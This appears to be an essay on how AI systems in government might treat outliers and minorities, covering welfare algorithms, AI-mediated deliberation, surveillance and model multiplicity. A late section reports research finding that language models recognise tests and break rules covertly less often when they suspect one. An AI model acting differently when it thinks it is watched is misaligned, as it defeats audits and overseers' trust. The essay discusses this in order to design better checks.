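In 2025 the UK's Home Office published the results of a pilot in which a language model summarised asylum interviews. It saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Officials could spend the saved time on applicants whose stories fit no familiar pattern. But a department with a backlog is more likely to ask them for more decisions per day, and then unusual applicants would get no extra attention and perhaps a faulty summary.

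### Languages, disabilities and appeals

AI can also help people deal with an office that hasn't changed its rules. This may matter most to people whose language few officials speak. In November 2025, Meta released speech-recognition software for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such software had covered. The software works better for some languages than others, and errors can be serious. In 2023 the magazine *Rest of World* reported that an American court had refused a Pashto speaker asylum after translation software changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, so that it no longer matched her interview.

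Much of the help AI gives people with disabilities comes from ordinary tools. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft's AI assistant in 2025, neurodivergent staff, such as those with dyslexia or ADHD, were more satisfied with it than their colleagues. This finding covers only satisfaction among people who already had government jobs, but claiming welfare benefits also involves drafting and summarising, so similar tools might help claimants.

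Appeals have the most room for improvement because so few people make them. KFF found that in 2023 patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the US government's health-insurance marketplaces denied, although insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients appealed. By 2025, services such as the start-up Counterforce Health were using AI to draft these appeals for patients. If AI cuts the time needed to write an appeal from a day to ten minutes, people with small or unusual claims have more reason to appeal.

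An appeal letter written with AI still has to be accurate. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases around the world in which someone had relied on material that AI had invented, such as rulings that don't exist. People with unusual claims are particularly at risk of this, since few real precedents resemble their cases. An agency could also use AI to refuse appeals with as little effort as it takes to write them. If South Africa's grant agency really rejects 99% of appeals, as its opponents claim, sending it ten times as many well-written letters might only lead to more rejections.

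### Cheap attention is also cheap surveillance

An AI that can read two million files to find people who deserve an exception can also search them for people who deserve suspicion. Suppose a government wants to spend an hour a month reading the posts and messages of each of its 10 million adults. Paying officials $50 an hour to do this would cost $6 billion a year, while an AI that did it for $1 per person per month would cost $120 million. The office worker whose opinion is a crime may have escaped notice until now mainly because reading her posts wasn't worth an official's time.

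In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The students are a small group with few political rights, and the software could easily mistake a joke or a quotation for support.

The two uses are hard to separate because people have to disclose personal information to get an exception. The sailor has to explain twenty years of voyages under six flags to get his pension. A woman who asks for different working hours because of her religion has to name the religion. A government that can read such explanations with little effort will be tempted to keep them, and a person who fears this may prefer to be misjudged by a crude rule.

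### The Habermas Machine

Better treatment of individual cases doesn't help people who object to the rule itself. But AI might make it easier for them and the majority to find terms both can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

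1. About five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule selected the best few.
3. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and then each wrote a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system wrote new versions that took the criticisms into account, and the participants ranked those too.

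To compare the machine with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

The machine also left groups less divided. The gap in size between a group's two sides on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups where people read one another's opinions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and found a similar increase. Views there moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

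The effect on dissenters is less clear. The researchers scored each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the group statement. The smaller side made up 29% of participants on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share, and 0.36 after the criticisms. Yet when people changed their minds, they moved towards the majority more often. The larger side grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20 to 26%.

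So the text moved towards the minority's view while the people moved towards the majority's. The dissenters may have heard better arguments, or may have found it easier to give in once a statement acknowledged them. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority, which is some evidence that the shift wasn't caused by simple pressure. Independent raters saw no difference between the machine's and the human statements in whether they included the minority's view.

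### From groups of five to a country

In these experiments, "minority" means whoever took the less popular side of one question in a group of five. Members of minority groups in the usual sense may rarely take part. If one person in 1,000 has a trait, a randomly chosen assembly of 200 people has only an 18% chance of including anyone with it.

A system that read everyone's opinion could solve this, and models can now handle enough text to do so for groups of a thousand or more. But large summaries seem to lose unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise the opinions of 1,000 Americans on tariffs, and of another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. It then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs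 and about 0.02 on AI. They were also lower for people whose answers were unusual in content, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For groups picked at random, the gap was almost zero.

The people who felt like outsiders and the people who gave unusual answers hardly overlapped. One person who felt like an outsider wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, much as many others had. A woman who used AI to help ferment kombucha, which almost nobody else mentioned, didn't think of herself as a minority. An organiser who invited people to say whether their views had been left out would therefore miss many of the real outliers. The gaps are small, and the model that measured them matched human judgments only moderately well, so they are better evidence that a tendency exists than of how large it is.

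The voting rule inside the Habermas Machine could also fail a small group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the machine drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins. Tessler and colleagues measured influence as an average, so their result can't rule out such a case.

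Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the people could block a statement if all its members preferred the same 70% of the alternatives to it. Under this rule, a minority of just over 1% could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99 statements. The sailor, one person among millions, could block only something he liked less than almost every alternative. The researchers tested the rule on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, not those of real groups.

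Other critics object to the goal. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces politics to private exchanges with a computer. Participants never meet, so dissenters can't find allies among them. The designers also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it may exclude the questions that matter most to a despised group.

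*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they distrusted AI. If distrust is more common in groups that governments have used software against, these deliberations will include too few of the people whose views are most needed. Other people may trust AI too much. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted an AI mediator because they misunderstood its design, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*.

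Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the main experiments. The nearest thing to a field test used different software. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online dialogues held from April to July 2024, in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in their own languages. The organisers mainly ranked each proposal by its support in whichever group liked it least, so the larger side couldn't outvote the smaller ones. GPT-4 models then turned the top-ranked proposals into joint statements, and at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with each statement. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to agree, and the statements were non-binding appeals, but reaching such agreement during a war is impressive.

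### What people who do not fit would need

Making it cheaper to give each case attention helps the sailor only if he can explain the flags in his own words and somebody has the authority to depart from the rule. If the regulations treat a database match as final, as South Africa's often did, an agent could understand his letter perfectly and still refuse him. The department would also have to set aside some of the money it saves for unusual cases, or that money will go towards faster decisions on typical ones.

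The shipowner needs a system that flags which of its decisions are guesses. If only three files resemble hers, making files easier to read won't produce more, although an agent might find similar patients in foreign medical journals. Neither she nor the sailor is likely to work out alone why the system failed them, so both would depend on outsiders who can inspect it and order changes.

The retired bus driver needs influence over the objective. Mediation could give him some if pensioners take part and the ministry has to either adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing. People who don't want to talk to an AI would need another way to be heard.

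The office worker would gain only if the state couldn't use what people tell the rehabilitation scheme or an AI mediator to prosecute them. A law could forbid this, and engineers could delete the records after each decision. But her government has made her opinion a crime, so it is unlikely to pass that law or order the deletion.

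## What could happen to people who do not fit?

People who differ from the norm are unlikely to all be treated the same way. A government that would never protect the office worker might still pay for the shipowner's therapy, because her disease threatens nobody and treating it makes the health ministry look good. Most of the possible outcomes fall under six headings, ordered roughly from best to worst for the person concerned.

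1. Accommodation: the society changes a rule or spends extra so that the person can live about as well as others.
2. Neglect: nobody wishes the person harm, but nobody plans for them either.
3. Pressure to conform: being different stays legal but becomes more and more trouble.
4. Separation: people who differ live in communities under their own rules.
5. Exclusion: the person can't get things that others take for granted, such as a bank account or a clinic appointment.
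6. Persecution: the state looks for such people in order to punish or change them.

The list ranks the possibilities by harm to a typical victim, not by total harm, and one society can show several of them at once. If neglect shortened half a million lives by two years each, the total loss would be a million years, compared with 200,000 years if 10,000 dissenters were jailed for 20 years each.

Four cases show how much the outcomes can differ. The first two are the shipowner and the office worker. The third is a family that lives in caravans, follows seasonal work and has no fixed address. The fourth is a religious community of 400 households that refuses any digital identity because its members believe it is the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation.

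### Accommodation while it is cheap

Governments tend to accommodate people when somebody has noticed the problem, the cost is small and no powerful group objects. Rare diseases often meet all of these conditions. In 1983 the United States began offering tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales to companies that developed drugs for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Around ten such drugs had reached the market in the previous decade, and regulators have approved hundreds since.

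The closest precedent for the religious community is less encouraging. Many Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds property in common, believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed. From 1974 the Canadian province of Alberta gave them driving licences without a photo. In 2003 it made photos compulsory for everyone so that it could build a facial-recognition database to prevent identity fraud. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the rule in 2009 by four votes to three, partly because Hutterites could hire drivers. A dissenting judge objected that the exemption concerned about 250 Hutterites, while more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so weren't in the database either.

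The exemption lasted 29 years and ended when a new system made complete records seem valuable. An AI-run society would probably have many systems like that, and each would give officials a reason to resent exceptions they used to ignore.

### Neglect

A society can neglect a group without anyone deciding to, because the group is too small or scattered to show up in the figures that officials watch. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists minority-language speakers and communities with little internet access among the groups that training data can under-represent. Even records designed to reveal such gaps may omit the caravan family. England's census added a category for Gypsies and Irish Travellers in 2011, but more than a decade later the health service's standard ethnic codes still followed the 2001 census, which had no such category. A hospital that relied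 on those codes couldn't have found out whether it was failing Travellers.

For the family, neglect might mean an application that won't go through without an address, or an appointment letter sent to a campsite they left in May. The shipowner can pay to get out of it. The office worker would welcome neglect, and the religious community might too, so the order of the list doesn't hold for everyone.

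### Conformity without force

A way of life can disappear without anyone banning it. The census counted 4,419 speakers of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, in 1901 and 529 in 1931. Parents had been speaking English to their children because English helped people get jobs. The last native speaker, Ned Maddrell, died in 1974.

The best account of this kind of pressure is still Mill's *On Liberty*. He thought that Victorians had stopped asking what they wanted and instead asked what people of their station usually did, until they had no wishes "except for what is customary". He also noticed that tolerance depended on how many people shared a taste. A man could like or dislike rowing without blame because both groups were too large to suppress, but a person who did "what nobody does" could face a lunacy hearing and lose his property to his relatives. Mill added that this despotism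 of custom could coexist with constant change, as long as everyone changed together.

In an AI-run society, the pressure to conform could come from defaults. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that at one large American company, 49% of employees had joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% of new staff when the company enrolled everyone who didn't object. Most of those people were probably better off. But if the defaults are identity checks by phone and school places tied to an address, a religious community that avoids phones and a family with no fixed address would have to opt out again and again.

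Prices can do more damage than defaults, even when they look fair. Suppose the state keeps a paper counter open for the religious community at a cost of $150,000 a year and splits the cost equally among the 400 households that use it, charging each $375. The most a household would pay to avoid digital identity varies evenly from nothing to $2,000, and any household that finds the price too high switches to digital identity permanently. In the first year 75 households switch, which raises the price to $462 for the other 325. A few more then switch, and the number settles at about 300 households paying $500 each.

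Now suppose the counter costs $210,000, which is 40% more. In the first year 105 households give in, and the price for the rest rises to $712. Departures slow for a while and then speed up, and after 13 years nobody is left. At the lower cost, the community lost only a quarter of its members. In both cases the state never charges more than the service costs.

Advice is harder to judge. Suppose an AI assistant truthfully tells a girl in the community that people with her grades do well as accountants in the city. Mill gave three reasons for not simply following what has worked for others. Their experience may be too narrow or they may have misread it, it may not suit someone else's case, and even if it does, a person who copies them exercises no judgment. A better assistant could deal with the first two problems, but the third gets worse as the advice improves, because people have less reason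 to think for themselves.

People already take advice from parents and priests, and an AI assistant might suggest to a girl a life that no one in her village has heard of. Mill remarked that a man can't get boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. AI could tailor lives to individuals in the same way, but whether it did would depend heavily on which choices its defaults and prices encouraged.

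### Communities of their own

If the pressure comes from living under one system, people who differ could try living under another. Mill argued that a society needs "experiments of living", because people are fallible and can only learn what a way of life is worth by trying it. Most experiments fail, but others can copy the few that succeed.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick based a design for a whole society on a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed, among others, Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. If not, no single utopia would suit everyone. He also thought no planner could work out the right set of communities in advance, so he proposed a framework in which people can found communities, join any that admit them, and leave when they like. Communities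 that people abandon die out. Each community may be as strict as its members wish, even communist or puritanical, but a central authority stops communities from attacking one another and protects the right to leave.

A minority can form its own community without persuading the majority. It needs only enough willing members and somewhere to live. Competition between communities also helps, since one that treats useful members badly will lose them to another.

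Nozick saw several of the difficulties himself. In his ideal model, people can imagine any community into existence, but in the real world there may not be enough like-minded people to form one. Moving is expensive, learning about other communities takes effort, and some communities will try to keep their members from learning about them. People in his model also receive roughly what their presence is worth to others, so the retired bus driver would probably receive little unless his neighbours were generous or fond of him.

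Children do not choose the community they are born into. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that Nozick's framework would include highly illiberal communities. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he left open how to ensure this when their parents object. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have found out what the children wanted.

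Adults may also find it too hard to leave. In 1970 two Hutterites whom their colony had expelled asked the Supreme Court of Canada for a share of its property and got nothing. *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), by the political theorist Susan Moller Okin, argues that in many patriarchal groups women have the most reason to leave but are the least able to, because of early marriage and poor schooling. A right to leave protects them only if someone pays for schooling and a place to go, which takes more than a state that just keeps the peace. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework for utopia amounts to the minimal state Nozick wanted.

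It is also unclear who would police the borders, and Nozick set aside the problem of how to control his central authority. Apartheid South Africa shows what can happen when one side draws the borders. From 1970 it assigned Black South Africans citizenship of poor "homelands", and used the supposed independence of some of these to strip millions of people of their South African citizenship.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that two sides could use "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement between them. They could build the system together, but the less expert side might miss a hidden flaw. Or the less expert side, if it were able, could design the system and let the other side inspect it. A community that refuses digital identity would probably struggle with either approach and have to trust outside engineers.

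Even a fair version of separation would suit only one of the four cases, the religious community, which might thrive. The family needs to cross other people's land, so more borders would make its life harder. The few hundred people with the shipowner's disease are too few to staff a hospital of their own. The office worker wants to change how her own country treats sick people, and moving away would mean giving up on that.

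### Exclusion from goods and services

Exclusion becomes likely when many necessities depend on the same check, and whoever runs the check loses nothing by wrongly refusing someone. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, is the closest present parallel. In a large randomised experiment published in 2020, Karthik Muralidharan and two colleagues studied its introduction for food rations in the state of Jharkhand. Little changed for the average household, but households that hadn't previously linked an identity number to their ration card received about 10% less food. In 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it.

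A government could say that the religious community excludes itself, since any member could register tomorrow. That argument is reasonable for a library card but much weaker for food or medicine, because members must either go without or break a commandment. The family, however, can't comply even if it wants to, and it faces the systemic rejection described earlier if every shop and clinic uses the same identity check.

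Courts might not help people who do not fit. American judges have traditionally been most willing to intervene when the political process has failed a minority. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that privatisation, prediction and automation together could widen the gaps in that protection. Privatisation matters particularly because most American constitutional rights bind the government, not a private company that runs identity checks.

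In *On Being an Outlier*, Williams describes how an insurer refused to cover an antibiotic that a doctor had ordered for Carrie Ann Lucas, a disability lawyer. She took a drug she was allergic to and died of complications in February 2019. Williams presents this and similar stories as a warning about algorithms, but doesn't identify an algorithm that made any of the decisions. The stories better support another of the essay's claims, that cleaner data won't help if the people asking the questions already think a disabled life is worth less.

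### Persecution, sometimes next door to kindness

To persecute people for a difference, rulers must see it as a threat and be able to find those who show it. Records make those people easier to find. From 1912, France made travelling people carry identity booklets with their photographs and fingerprints. It interned more than 6,000 of them during the Second World War, and abolished the last special travel papers only in 2017.

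The nearest parallel to the office worker's case is East Germany. Under a 1976 directive, its secret police, the Stasi, quietly wrecked dissidents' careers and friendships, often without arresting anyone. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million. A government with automated enforcement might need far fewer people to do the same.

A state can mistreat one small group while working hard to help another. In 2021, a few years after sending huge numbers of Uyghurs to camps, the Chinese government bargained with a drug company over nusinersen, a treatment for the rare disease spinal muscular atrophy. Its negotiator said on camera that no small group should be abandoned. The drug had cost nearly 700,000 yuan a dose when it first went on sale in China. The government got the price down to about 33,000 yuan, and public insurance covered much of that.

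The negotiator may well have meant it, since patients with a muscle disease ask for something the state is proud to give. The following is conjecture about how the four cases might turn out in a rich, efficient AI-run society whose government disliked criticism.

| Case | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Accommodation | Treating her is popular and threatens nobody |
| Caravan family | Neglect, then exclusion as more services require an address | Nobody gains by helping them |
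| Religious community | Pressure to conform, or separation | Its refusal leaves gaps in the records |
| Office worker | Persecution | The government treats her opinion as a danger |

### When would it be a catastrophe?

Writers on catastrophic risk mostly use definitions that depend little on what happens to small groups. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* grades a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly each one suffers) and its probability. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum, Ord divides these dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people in them want them. The forum suggests North Korea as a real, though local, example.

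Killing every member of a people of 50,000 would remove about 0.0006% of humanity. Those deaths would barely count under a definition of existential catastrophe based on humanity's total prospects, just as errors about a minority barely change average loss. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost expected value with ones based on lost potential, but 50,000 people are a tiny share of the total under either. *Calamity Theory* criticizes existential-risk studies for paying stunningly little attention to research on genocide.

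Genocide under international law has no minimum number of deaths. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. That covers the religious community, and the family if it is Roma. It doesn't cover the office worker, because the drafters left out political groups, or people harmed by neglect, because nobody intended to destroy their group.

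A more useful threshold would apply to each group separately, as the worst-group rule does, and ignore intent. Treatment would count as a catastrophe for a group if it caused a large share of the members to lose their lives, their freedom or the means to go on living as they do, and nobody could put it right within their lifetimes. Outliers have no group, so one would have to count everyone the same system had harmed that badly. Any exact share would be arbitrary, but persecution of the whole religious community would clearly qualify. A refusal rule that killed thousands of patients with different rare diseases would also qualify, but one wrongly refused pension would not.

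The list does not rank these outcomes by how hard they are to reverse. A new government can free prisoners, but conformity may be harder to undo because the people who would have wanted to undo it no longer exist. Bostrom and Shulman warn against early permanent choices for this reason, particularly ones that could remove the wish to reverse them. Manx has partly revived because linguists had recorded Maddrell and other speakers, and some children on the island now go to a Manx-speaking primary school. A way of life that nobody had recorded would be harder to revive.

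*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that societies have often corrected themselves before a technology trapped them, and that a gradual decline could end in a sudden revolt. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of steady decline. But a revolt needs many angry people, so the argument gives more hope about harms to the majority than about harms to 400 households.

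### Minorities in futures that most people would call good

Some of these outcomes could persist in a future that nearly everyone liked. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, "benevolent dictator", an AI enforces strict rules and most people view this as a good thing, but the summary doesn't cover what happens to those who disagree. Tegmark's AI divides the world into sectors with different ways of life, including a pious one, and lets people move between them. This is close to Nozick's framework, with the AI policing the borders between sectors.

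In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, then ask what could still be wrong with it. It might ban some of the most valuable goods because most people find them unnatural. Its people might live nearly identical lives. Some groups might live short, natural lives alongside others with very long, enhanced ones. A few people might see the mistake but be unable to outvote the majority.

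One suggestion is to treat a future's value as the product of many factors, so that one bad factor can spoil the rest. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the product is only 35% of its maximum. How much this helps a minority depends on whether its treatment counts as a separate factor. If its treatment only feeds into average wellbeing, it barely affects the total.

Bostrom and Shulman are more specific, proposing at least a "fantastically good life" for each person and some influence for a broad range of values, including religious ones. They also expect that digital minds could one day get far more out of each unit of resources than humans do, so humans might become the small group asking for a share. Giving humans 0.01% of all resources would leave digital minds with almost everything, and might still be at least 90% as good for ordinary humans as having it all. By the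 same reasoning, a society that rich could accommodate the shipowner, the family and the religious community using a tiny share of its resources.

That can prevent neglect and most exclusion, if anyone makes the effort, but some disagreements are not about resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on pro-life views the present world is a moral catastrophe, because more than 70 million abortions take place each year. Someone who believes that would not be satisfied with a planet of her own where nobody has an abortion. She wants abortions to stop everywhere, and most of the people she would have to overrule think that stopping them would itself be a catastrophe.

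## Why is it hard to predict which of these will happen?

Nobody can predict with much confidence which of the six outcomes the caravan family or the sailor would face. This is partly because of gaps in knowledge that more research could fill. But the outcome also depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, so it would be hard to predict even with perfect data.

### An objective nobody has chosen

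Suppose a government's AI has money for one improvement to public services this year. A faster website would save a million residents one minute each, or about 16,700 hours in total. A travelling office would save 30 hours each for 500 caravan families who can't use the website, or 15,000 hours. A system that adds up the hours chooses the website. But if its objective counts each hour lost by people who can't use the website as 1.2 hours, the families' total rises to 18,000 and the system chooses the travelling office.

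So a family could get neglect or accommodation depending on whether one number is 1.0 or 1.2. Governments use numbers like this. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies let officials count a pound as worth about two and a half times as much to a household on half the median income as to one on the median income. The voting rule can matter just as much. In the public-holidays example, the compromise won only if the minority was larger than a third of the country.

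Engineers could find these tipping points in advance by running a system with many different weights and reporting which decisions change. The caravan family would then know how precarious its position is, but not which weight the government will choose or how long it will keep that weight. American officials, for example, took only about eighteen months to withdraw much of their protection against unintended discrimination.

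### Equally accurate models, different people

Engineers can get very different models from the same objective and data. Suppose a benefits office trains two models, and each is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claimants. The models never disagree if those are the same 100 people, but they disagree about 200 if the two groups have no one in common. Either way, the office sees 90% accuracy for both. If the sailor is one of the 200, his pension depends on which model the office installed.

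Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of a crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, traces it to developers' choices, some of which are arbitrary, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the random steps in training). According to the review, research can remove only part of it, because better data and methods can make up for a small sample but not for randomness or unrecorded factors in the process that produced the data.

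Choosing between two models that are about equally accurate can change people's scores, and estimates of how many people this affects vary widely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two models for a field experiment at a selective American university, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73.2% of 19,545 applicants different scores on a ten-step scale. For about a fifth of all applicants, the scores were at least three steps apart.

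In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much more agreement. They built 78 models to predict which people leaving prison in Catalonia would return within five years for a new crime, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. Each model was wrong about roughly a third of people, and models with that error rate could in principle agree only 55% of the time.

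The two results are compatible because one model can place an applicant at step six of a scale and another at step seven, and both can still give the same yes or no. Singh and Castillo also kept only models that met extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation, which may have limited how much the models could differ.

Most of the disagreement in Catalonia concerned people close to the cut-off. Earlier research cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) found the same pattern and also found that disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups. Singh and Castillo found high agreement in every group they checked, but they grouped people by age, sex and nationality, so their result provides little evidence about outliers.

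An office can at least find out whom this affects by training several models and comparing them. Singh and Castillo suggest then giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models. Compared with their basic model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. The policy suits punishments better than scarce goods such as places in rehabilitation. For medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models disagree less, and that combining several models and giving no answer in some cases helps further. Someone then has to decide the cases in which the models give no answer.

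The admissions experiment shows how much a human decision-maker can matter. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the whole application. When the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would increase admissions by a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. Still, the officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary difference between scores from affecting who was admitted. In an AI-run society, the score alone could decide, and nothing would then limit the effect of that difference.

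### Amsterdam's welfare check

Correcting a known bias can also shift the harm to other people. This happened in Amsterdam with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had seen the childcare benefits affair and wanted to do better. It left nationality, gender and age out of the model, consulted outside experts and an advisory council that included welfare recipients, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

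The original model's results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show how hard it is even to tell whom a model disadvantages.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

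Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch people. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all such measures, and no experiment can settle which one matters most. The city chose to equalise the number of wrong flags per 100 applicants in each group, because an investigation burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

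In a trial on applications from 2021 and early 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and errors that the model could learn from the data. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people widened. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

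In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Before the reweighting, it had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. The pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

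Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This difference probably explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged different ones. The live applicants may have differed from those of earlier years, and chance may have contributed, since there were only about three months of data. Caseworkers had also tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The live model's errors went in the same direction, but the city could no longer compare their size with that of the caseworkers' errors.

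Longer pilots and constant monitoring would catch such reversals sooner, but there is always some risk that a correction fitted to last year's applicants won't work for this year's. The advisory council had a different objection, which would have applied even to a perfectly balanced model. In 2022 it told the city to stop because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate.

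### One person in 100,000

Amsterdam could detect its problem because women and Dutch citizens are large groups. Suppose instead that a system mistreats people with a trait that one person in 100,000 has. If an auditor examined 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, there would be about a nine in ten chance that none involved a person with the trait. The auditor would need to examine about 300,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including even one.

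Estimating an error rate requires checking far more decisions. If the auditor found 30 such people and the system had treated all of them correctly, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. The auditor would have to check about three million decisions to find those 30, and a country of ten million would have only about 100 people with the trait.

Together, rare traits can affect many people. If there were 1,000 traits this rare and they occurred independently, about 1% of the population would have at least one. In the same country, that would be 100,000 people, and an ordinary audit would miss nearly all of them.

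The auditor could also look for unusual cases deliberately. A patients' association could help her find people with the shipowner's disease, or she could submit invented files as a test. Both methods work only for traits that somebody has thought of. A language model could write thousands of files describing strange but plausible lives for her to submit. This seems worth trying, but nearly all models name the oak when asked for a tree, so they may also keep producing the same few oddities.

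### When a model can recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if a system behaves differently during the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but language models can learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

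In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. That year, OpenAI and the research group Apollo found that models broke rules covertly less often when they wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. A model's good behavior in a test may therefore be partly due to its recognizing the test.

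This could be a particular problem for outliers, although I know of no experiment that has checked. An invented file about a sailor with six flags may look more contrived than one about a typical pensioner. If so, the tests meant to protect unusual people would be the easiest to recognise, and their results would be the least reliable.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. An agency could similarly check a random sample of its agent's real decisions afterwards, so the model would have no artificial test to recognise. This would remove most of the obstacle for typical cases, but auditors would still have almost no rare cases to examine.

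### People change when a system scores them

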